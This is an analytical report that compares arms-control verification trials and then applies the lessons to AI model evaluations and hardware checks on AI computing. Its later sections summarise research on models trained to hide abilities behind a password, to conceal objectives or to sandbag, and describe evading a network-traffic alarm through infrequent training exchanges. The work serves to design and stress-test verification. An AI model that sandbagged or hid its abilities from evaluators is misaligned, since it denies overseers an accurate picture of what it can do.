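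On this theory, a useful trial has to show that a procedure gives enough evidence of compliance without revealing much else. By that standard, the yield figures from the 1988 experiment mattered less than the finding that a foreign team could work beside a nuclear device without learning its design. The British practice inspections had a similar purpose.

The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles reached a similar solution. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

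### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this problem is worse for some weapons than for others. Almost all military technologies have civilian counterparts, but they differ in two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical size and traces, whether the two uses share a production process, where and how armed forces deploy the weapon, and how fast a civilian product can be converted to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector who checks one weapon will also learn about many other things.

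Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies by these properties and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian technology | Fewest obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, combat aircraft |
| Hard to tell from civilian technology | Agreements possible, often with intrusive inspections: production of nuclear material, chemical weapons | Agreements mostly fail: biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons |

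Anti-satellite weapons belong in the last group. American and Soviet talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the necessary inspections might disclose sensitive information.

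The scheme predicts that the biological weapons protocol would fail. The United States raised the same two objections when it rejected the protocol in 2001, arguing that inspections would detect too few violations and would reveal too much sensitive information.

The contrast with chemical weapons is less convincing than it looks in the table. When Vaynman and Volpe introduce their categories, they describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised weapons with widespread civilian counterparts. They then class chemical technology as niche because armed forces had few uses for it, but class modern biotechnology as highly integrated. This matches the outcomes, but their reason for the chemical classification would apply to biology too. Although governments did conclude the 1972 biological convention, they count it as support for their theory because it lacks working verification,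 so only a biological treaty with effective inspections would have counted against them.

The two nuclear test treaties avoid much of the dual-use problem because they restrict an event rather than a technology. An explosion for digging a canal produces much the same seismic signal as a weapon test of equal size. Negotiators in the 1970s therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to both, through companion treaties. The 1996 treaty bans both, so under either approach nobody has to judge the purpose of an explosion to decide whether it broke the rules.

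### Comparing the four trials

The theories suggest seven questions to ask about each trial and the treaty it served.

| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the dispute about a measurable quantity? | Yes, the yield | Partly; mainly about access | Partly; mainly about whether very small tests mattered | No, about the purpose of legal work |
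| Did the adversaries take part? | Yes | Partly; most trials were national | Yes | Not in the trial visits, but in separate three-country visits |
| Was the trial run on the real object? | Yes, full-size explosions | Partly; real sites, nothing hidden | Mostly; real network, few nuclear explosions | Partly; real sites, nothing hidden |
| Were the results published? | Partly; the United States withheld yields | Mostly | Yes | Mostly; summaries of the trial visits |
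| Did the leaders already want the treaty? | Yes, with new verification | Yes | Many did; India and most US senators did not | Divided; the US government did not in 2001 |
| Whom did the treaty cost? | Almost nobody, since both sides already observed the limit | Owners of stockpiles; chemical companies | Weapons laboratories; states that wanted to test | Drug companies; defence laboratories |
| Who could block it? | Either government, or 34 senators | No single state; 34 senators could keep the United States out | Any of 44 states | In practice, a major power |

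Some of these scores are debatable. American leaders wanted the threshold treaty's new protocol by 1988, but many did not want the complete ban that might follow it. The chemical convention imposed costs, but American companies expected to lose more if the United States stayed out.

Trial quality does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The seismic rehearsals involved rival governments, used real data for years and published their results, but the test ban is still not in force. The United States kept Soviet yields secret after the 1988 experiment, and the threshold treaty took effect anyway. Secrecy may have mattered less there because the two governments that had to decide both had the data. The last two rows fit the outcomes better, since the successful treaties either required little sacrifice from the decisive parties or were difficult for one state to block.

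### Testing the explanations

A successful trial does not guarantee that a treaty will enter into force, as the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows. A trial is not necessary either. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force in 1963 without a comparable trial because it left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification regime, so its negotiators had no inspection procedure to try out. Governments that cannot agree on inspections can narrow the treaty or leave inspections out.

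The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is evidence against the idea that treaties need a trial when they depend on access to another state's territory. It had extensive on-site inspections and was in force by June 1988, two months before the first joint nuclear explosion. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to new inspection rules and a change of mind in Moscow, and do not describe a joint rehearsal.

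Technical maturity does not explain all four cases. Methods for monitoring the test ban kept improving after 1999, but the treaty still has not entered into force. The Congressional Research Service counted 35 of the 44 required ratifications in March 2008, and the number is 35 again in 2026. In the threshold case, seismologists already had good methods for combining data from different seismic waves when the Senate hearings failed in 1987. Maturity better explains why the biological protocol stalled, because nobody had a method that reliably exposed hidden weapons work. But it does not explain why many governments were willing to accept the protocol despite that weakness.

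Domestic politics explains the American votes better than it explains what happened to the treaties. The two-thirds rule was the same in 1990, 1997 and 1999, so it alone cannot explain the different results. Support for the treaties differed. Industry and the armed forces backed the chemical convention, while senior officers' support for the test ban could not outweigh former defence secretaries' doubts about untested warheads. But even if the Senate had approved the test ban in 1999, other states whose ratification it required would still have been outside it, and the biological protocol failed before any legislature could consider it.

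Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition is a problem only because the conflict between openness and secrecy is usually severe, so each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The 1999 vote is hard to explain this way. Most of the monitoring network needs no access to military sites, and the objection about ageing warheads had nothing to do with inspections. Gallagher's account fits this vote better, because some opponents did not want the ban at any level of verification.

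Political will fits all four cases, but partly because one can always infer from a treaty's success that leaders wanted it. A fair test has to use what people said and did beforehand. By that standard, the president's will was not enough in 1999, since Clinton had been the first leader to sign the test ban. The senators and foreign governments who could block the treaty also had to want it. None of the four agreements took effect against the wishes of a party whose consent it legally needed.

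In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that successful agreements combined the aims of disarmament, stability and military advantage, which may help explain why such different people consent to them. The Senate's 1990 resolution, for example, endorsed both further testing and talks on ending it. The chemical convention appealed both to supporters of disarmament and to officers who wanted other countries to give up weapons that the United States was already destroying. In 1999, however, many senators saw the test ban as serving only disarmament and weakening the arsenal.

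The measurement-dispute explanation has strong support only for the threshold treaty, where the trial addressed the senators' main doubt. Hardly anyone disputed the detection figures in 1999, and the useful trials for the chemical convention dealt with secrecy, not measurement. A trial is therefore most likely to help ratification when a test can answer the main doubt and the doubters have little else to lose from the treaty.

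### Do trials produce political will or follow it?

The 1988 experiment came late in a political change. Coe and Vaynman date the Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection to the missile talks of 1985 to 1987. Memoirs and records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, show the leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. By the time foreign ministers signed the agreement on joint explosions at a summit, both governments were seeking agreements, and this willingness to cooperate made the trial possible.

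Other things changed between the trial and the Senate vote. In February 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, and a cloud drifted over a town about 45 miles from the Kazakh test site. According to Van der Vink and Paine, 5,000 people came to a protest meeting in the Kazakh capital at two days' notice. Early in 1990 the Soviet government announced that it would end testing in Kazakhstan within three years. More accurate missiles and better methods for calculating the yield of untested designs had also made very large tests less valuable. Both sides therefore gave up less by accepting the treaty in 1990 than they would have ten years earlier.

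The successful Senate vote therefore followed a trial, an improvement in relations and a fall in the value of large tests, and one vote is not enough evidence to separate their effects. The evidence that the trial influenced the treaty's text is much stronger, because the negotiators wrote the trial's working procedures into the protocol. Without the trial, the two governments might still have ratified some version of the treaty, but probably later or with vaguer rules on measurement.

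The two superpowers had long disagreed about whether verification or commitment should come first. According to Krass's book for SIPRI, early in the Cold War the United States regarded promises to disarm without assured control as empty, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage. The old Soviet objection would have applied to a trial held before any commitment. The threshold treaty made the experiment easier to accept because both governments had already committed themselves to its limit.

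The seismic experts worked in the opposite order, beginning in 1976, eighteen years before governments opened negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley cites them as evidence that joint technical testing can precede political agreement. Their pace still depended on politics, but when governments wanted a treaty, the experts could give them a working design. Negotiators on biological weapons had no comparable practical experience in 1991, and by the time they had a full draft, the American government had turned against it.

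The chemical trials came between these extremes. Most of them followed the Soviet Union's decision to open its sites but took place before governments had settled the rules on access. They shaped the treaty's text, but there is little evidence that they persuaded anyone to want a treaty.

Gallagher suggests that the way governments make verification decisions may also change their incentives and their ability to cooperate, so she recommends more joint decision-making. But trust among participants may not extend to the people who decide on a treaty, as India's rejection of the test ban showed.

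### The Uppsala data

The *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* project at the Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, Sweden, allows researchers to look beyond the four cases. Its database covers arms control agreements over two centuries. At a workshop in April 2026, researchers used it to study whether governments agree on stronger verification for more dangerous weapons.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score gives the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. It also includes the independence of inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, provisions on satellites and other national means of monitoring, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored on average 13.97 points higher than the others, but individual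 scores varied widely.

| Agreement | Who accepted obligations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START, its successor | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran and several major powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | Many states | 36.47 |
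| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.82 |

START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both deal with weapons of mass destruction, but they are almost 40 points apart, nearly three times the average difference between high-risk and low-risk agreements. Miars and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain such exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does. They argue that the superpowers obtained strong verification because each had the same incentive and ability to demand it from the other. This explanation fits the contrast between the two-party threshold treaty and the biological protocol.

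The data support that conclusion less firmly than the scores suggest. The score counts provisions, and none of its six parts measures political conditions, so the researchers are interpreting the variation that danger doesn't explain as the effect of politics. They report no test of whether a 14-point gap among 31 agreements could arise by chance. The Iran deal also fits their account badly, because the nuclear limits and inspections applied to Iran alone. A high score means that an agreement provides for many checks, not that anyone tried them beforehand or that they worked, so the dataset contains no direct evidence about trials.

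A second paper from the same workshop, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, looked at timing. They examined 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They think strong verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Their category is loose, since their examples of independent inspection include the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, which relied on each side's own satellites. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

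### What four cases cannot prove

With seven questions and only four treaties, some pattern is likely to appear by luck. Suppose that each of seven traits was true of exactly two treaties and had nothing to do with the outcomes or with the other traits. There are six ways to choose two treaties out of four, so each trait would have a 1 in 6 chance of being true of only the two successes. The chance that this would happen for at least one of the seven is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72 percent.

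The date separates the successes from the failures as well as any of the seven questions does. The two successes entered into force in 1990 and 1997, and the failures came in 1999 and 2001. If the conditions for verified agreements were unusually good for a few years after the Cold War, as the count by Tefera and colleagues suggests, the quality of the trials may have made little difference. The cases are also not independent. The same Senate voted on three of the treaties, some of the same officials worked on more than one, and negotiators learned from earlier talks.

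The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles themselves, which had moved from launch pads like those of civilian rockets into underground silos. Even detailed archives may not settle the cause, because both changes happened in the same years and both accounts cite evidence from the time.

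A better test would include treaties that had no trial and treaties that failed. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, compiled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. Researchers could record which of these agreements had trials and compare the outcomes. They would still have to allow for governments tending to hold trials for treaties they already take seriously, because those treaties would probably succeed more often even if the trials had no effect.

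## Pilot evaluations of AI models

No treaty yet limits what an AI model may be able to do, but governments, companies and independent groups have begun trying out one way to check such a limit. In these evaluations, testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. The seismic experts were in a similar position when they began work, eighteen years before governments opened negotiations on a test ban.

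### Washington, Beijing and Paris in late 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

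On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

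Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Chinese state media (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods. Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit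 in Miami.

On 9 November in Paris, a separate group of governments and companies signed a declaration that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format.

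The Paris Call's promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers undertake to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could refuse almost any test without breaking the promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In this respect the Paris Call is closer to the voluntary peer reviews under the Biological Weapons Convention, where the host decides what visitors see, than to any inspection system that governments negotiated.

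### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, beginning with Britain and the United States in 2023. In November 2024 the European Union and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China, formed a network to compare methods. The Paris signatories said this network could make evaluation results more comparable between countries.

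The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it added claims that a supplied text did not support. They found that results could change with small differences in method or with techniques for running the model more cheaply, such as storing its weights with fewer digits. Two teams might therefore have tested slightly different versions of the model without knowing it.

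Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. Nine participants tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the results. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts requesting help with things such as violent crime or breaches of privacy. Human reviewers and another AI model then judged whether the models' answers were safe.

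The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the automatic judge compared with the human reviewers. A low safety score in Telugu could therefore mean that the safeguard was weak, that the translation had changed the request, or that the judge had scored the answer incorrectly. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer guidelines for reviewers and harder tests of the automatic judge's instructions.

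| Exercise | Model and tasks | Languages | Main reason for different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One downloadable model; knowledge, unsupported claims, language ability | Several | Small differences in method and in how teams ran the model |
| Early 2025 | Two downloadable models; five kinds of harmful request | Ten | Translation; disagreement between human and automatic judges |
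| Mid-2025 | Downloadable and closed models working as agents; data leaks, fraud, cyberattacks | Several | The set-up around the model |

In the third exercise, Singapore and Britain led tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by running programs or using websites. An agent's score depends on its tools, how long it is allowed to run, and the underlying model, so the participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores.

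The British and American AI safety institutes also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their general release in late 2024. The institutes ran partly different tasks, which gave broader coverage but meant that neither fully repeated the other's measurements.

All these hosts were willing, as in most of the chemical practice inspections. A country can test a rival's model without the rival's consent if the weights are public. In 2025 the American institute published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Like distant seismic monitoring, such a test needs no access to the other country, but it cannot be used on a model that a company keeps private.

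### Testing without handing over secrets

The developer of a closed model does not want to release weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The evaluator wants to keep the test questions private, because the developer could train the model on them and make the score meaningless. Questions about biological weapons can also be dangerous in themselves.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to test a way of running agreed calculations on private data without either party needing a copy of the other's secrets. Each party could inspect the code before it ran on the data and returned the agreed result. This resembles managed access, under which a chemical site could answer the inspectors' question while keeping other things covered.

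How much this protects depends on which results the parties agree to release. A single score reveals little about the test questions, while a full list of the model's answers could reveal most of them. If the evaluator may run hundreds of slightly different tests, the single scores together reveal more.

Fixing the code in advance also makes it harder to investigate unexpected results. John Walker advised chemical inspectors to follow audit trails and look for anomalies, but an evaluator who notices a strange answer has to write a new program and wait for the developer to approve it. A developer with something to hide could delay approval. Reading the code also does not prove that the computer ran it, or that the model tested was the one the company sells. Proving those things would require checks on the computing hardware.

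The demonstration is good evidence that the procedure is practical. But the parties wanted it to work, so, like the British practice inspections, it is weak evidence of how the procedure would work with a host that wants to deceive.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had much deeper access in autumn 2026. Anthropic let it see internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a checkable result, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The report attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

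In its assessment, METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider could hardly have established this from published information, and an evaluator who only wanted to please the host would not have written it. Access can therefore correct a company's declaration, much as the visit to the Butantan institute in Brazil gave its hosts a chance to correct theirs.

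But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in military inspections, where evidence of compliance also reveals things a rival can use. A company has good commercial reasons to withhold details of how it speeds up research, but it also has an interest in hiding evidence that looks bad, and readers of the published version cannot tell the two motives apart.

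The American government also withheld Soviet yields after the 1988 experiment, but both governments deciding on the treaty had the figures. In METR's evaluation, only METR and the company have seen the evidence, and everyone else has to trust METR. That may be enough for a voluntary report, but a foreign government would probably want its own expert present, or a second evaluator with the same access who could say whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.

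### Why the same model gets different scores

*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 analysis by the AI company Hugging Face, compared three programs that ran the MMLU test on the same models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 percent with one program, 63.6 with another and 48.8 with the third.

The programs used the same questions but worded the prompts slightly differently and scored the answers in different ways. One compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. Another required the correct letter to be the model's most likely next output. The third compared the probabilities of the complete answer texts, and LLaMA did much worse by that measure. Falcon 40B, a rival model, was 6.6 points behind LLaMA under the first program and 3.9 points ahead under the third.

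Evaluations of agents leave more room for such differences. InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 29 percent on it, and another team reported 72 percent. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) then reported 95 percent, using better instructions, ordinary tools and several attempts at each puzzle. The teams used different models, so the set-up does not explain the whole increase, but the last team did not train a new model.

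The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a probability p of solving a puzzle on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it scores 20 percent with one attempt and 67 percent with five. Both scores are correct, but a hacker who can try repeatedly cares about the five-attempt score, while a company that wants a reliable assistant cares about the one-attempt score.

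Tools, time limits and prompts affect an AI model's scores much as the rock under a test site affected seismic readings. They shift every result in the same direction, and repeating the measurement with the same set-up does not remove the shift. Analysts of explosions could estimate a bias correction from the properties of the rock. Evaluators have no general formula for such a correction, because a tool that greatly helps one model may do nothing for another.

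The direction of the error is also easier to predict. A poor set-up makes a model look less capable than it is, and only a few faults, such as test answers in the training data, make it look more capable. A score is therefore usually closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. The early American panel on Soviet yields tended to overestimate a rival, whereas an evaluator who does little to improve the set-up tends to underestimate the model, which would suit a developer that wants to stay below a limit.

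### Two teams, one model

Suppose two teams test the same model on 200 tasks, and one finds that it solves 80 (40 percent) while the other finds that it solves 100 (50 percent). If an agreement required the developer to notify other governments once a model reached 45 percent, the teams would disagree about whether the developer had to notify them.

Part of the gap could be luck, because 200 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the teams could have used. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 percentage points for each team. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

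√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) = 0.0495

The 10-point gap is then 2.02 standard errors. If the set-ups were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1 time in 23, which is unlikely enough to justify looking further.

The calculation changes if both teams used the same 200 tasks, since a model tends to solve the same easy ones each time and fail the same hard ones. Only the tasks on which the teams' results differ then help show whether their set-ups differ. Suppose the second team's model succeeded on 30 tasks that the first team's failed, and failed on 10 that the first team's solved. If the set-ups were equivalent, these 40 disagreements should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 1 time in 450, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

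Chance becomes a better explanation for the gap if each team wrote its own tasks in groups of close variants. With 20 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67. The gap shrinks to 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 1 time in 5. Readers therefore can't judge whether two scores conflict if the reports give only the percentages and the number of tasks.

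Adding tasks would not resolve the dispute. With 2,000 independent tasks each, the same 10-point gap would exceed six standard errors, so the teams would know that their set-ups differed but not which score to use.

### What a joint calibration would settle beforehand

The teams would have to compare their set-ups, for example by exchanging them. Each team would run the model with its own tools, prompts and limits, and then with the other team's. If both teams get the 50 percent score with the same set-up, the difference comes from something they have written down. If the same team gets it with both set-ups, one of the teams is doing something that the written instructions leave out. The 1988 experiment used a similar principle when both governments measured the same two explosions.

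Such an exercise would work only if the teams agreed on the following points before anyone saw a score.

| To fix in advance | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and how it runs | Cheaper ways of running a model can change its answers |
| Tasks, and who has seen them | A developer could train the model on the answers |
| Tools and prompts | Weak ones hide abilities |
| Limits on time, computing and attempts | More attempts can multiply a score |
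| Rule for scoring, and the judge | Each of the three MMLU programs had its own rule |
| Number of repeated runs | The same model can give different answers to the same prompt |
| What each side may publish or redact | Otherwise the host decides after seeing the results |

The standardised format in the Paris Call would help readers compare reports, but comparison requires much more than a shared format. In the 1991 seismic test, nearly all messages had the right format, yet the four data centres still produced different lists of events.

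Standard rules can also lead two teams to agree on a score that is too low, if both use the same weak set-up. Evaluators could report two figures, one from the common set-up for comparing models and one from each team's best effort to show how far a determined user might get. An agreement would have to specify which figure its limit applies to.

Calibration also needs a test case whose true value both sides know. For the seismologists, that was an explosion measured on site. AI researchers can make something similar by training a model to hide an ability. Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues did so in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Their models imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring out the hidden ability in full.

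### Trials with something to find

Some recent tests by AI researchers have included something hidden for the inspectors to find, unlike the practice inspections at chemical and biological sites. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

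The result was less encouraging when models concealed their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues at the UK institute had one group prepare five models, some of which deliberately performed badly on certain tests. A second group could not reliably identify those models. Questioning the models from outside failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Extra training on a correct example brought out the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an inspector who relied on it could accuse an innocent developer.

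Both experiments are small and use artificial deceptions, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones. They are still closer to what a treaty would need than the exercises with willing hosts. They suggest that an evaluator who can only send questions to a model will struggle to find something its developer wants to hide, and that one who can examine or train the model has a better chance. Developers will be most reluctant to let evaluators examine the weights or train the model.

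### Questions outside the reach of an evaluation

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. Developers can later improve the model with further training, and users can connect it to new software. If an agreement limited what a model can do, the parties would have to define which changes were significant enough to require evaluators to repeat the tests.

Testing a model cannot verify promises about how people behave. It would not show, for example, whether an officer had approved an attack before a military system carried it out, so it could not verify the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. Verifying that would require records of command decisions, which armed forces are unlikely to show to a rival.

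An evaluation covers only the models that a developer submits. A company or government could submit a weaker model and keep a stronger one for its own use, just as a state could leave a laboratory off its biological declaration. Evaluators could agree completely about the submitted model without learning that the other exists. To find the hidden model, inspectors would need evidence of the large amounts of computing normally required to train it.

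## Trials of hardware that verifies AI computing

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The data centre that houses them is harder to hide than the finished model, which can be copied onto a few disks. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement therefore start with compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. Engineers have begun to test hardware for these checks, mostly on a few chips at a time.

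### What governments would have to declare

An agreement could require each government to declare how many AI chips each of its sites holds, that no training run has passed a compute limit, and that the chips did the work it reported. A simple product links the number of chips to the limit:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. A site with 20,000 chips would reach the limit in 58 days, and a hidden site with 5,000 chips in 231 days. With an accurate chip count, other governments can therefore work out how much warning they would have.

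The declaration about what work the chips do is harder to check, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of such claims. An operator might want to prove that certain chips do only inference, that they run a model that has passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

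*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, calls for evidence that identifies every individual piece of work. Cankaya considers totals, such as the compute of a training run, too coarse to catch a determined cheat.

### Chip counts and site visits

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records give a first estimate of how many each country has. Governments would then declare where the chips are. Satellites can find large data centres by their power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors can visit the declared sites to look for a random sample of the listed chips by serial number. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

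Such a count can expose chips that have left a declared site, but not chips that a government never declared. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

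Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI study, argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that are not ready. For example, an inspector who can follow the cables can confirm that no fast link joins two groups of chips, without relying on sensors in either group. Cankaya's design relies on the same idea. Guards and cameras would record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, because Cankaya does not expect seals alone to stop a capable state from tampering.

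Posting foreign guards in data centres is technically sound, but it replaces a technical problem with a political one. The same data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The United States gave up its own proposal for "anytime, anywhere" chemical weapons inspections partly because it feared espionage, and foreign guards would stay in a data centre much longer than inspectors.

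### Power and network signals

Analysts can roughly estimate compute from electricity use without anyone entering the computing halls. They measure the energy the chips use and divide it by the energy that type of chip needs per operation. The energy per operation also varies with the kind of work, so a value taken from one workload can bias every estimate for another, just as the Nevada formula biased estimates of the size of Soviet explosions. Analysts therefore have to calibrate the conversion on work of known size.

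Sensors of this kind give noisy, coarse data, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers that the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May. Coarse data can be an advantage between rival states because it reveals less.

Network traffic distinguishes training from inference more clearly. When many groups of chips train one model together, they must exchange corrections to all its parameters after every step. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, each group would send about 1.3 terabytes per step and receive the same amount. At one step every ten seconds, that is roughly 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering requests needs to transfer only text, about 1.4 megabytes a second, so training needs more than 100,000 times as much traffic.

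Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether network traffic can distinguish AI training from inference, using two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation, the heaviest kind of inference they tried, peaked near 700 kilobytes a second. An alarm set at 1 megabyte a second separated training from inference, except when a server first loaded a model.

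They then tried to evade the alarm with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

A physical cap on the connection would be less effective against DiLoCo than the alarm was. At 2 gigabytes a second, the ordinary run needed only about an hour and a half to move its 10 terabytes. Under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, that would take 116 days, about 2,000 times as long. DiLoCo would need to move only 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours under the cap. That is about 20 times as long as the uncapped ordinary run, a delay that a patient cheat with many chips might accept.

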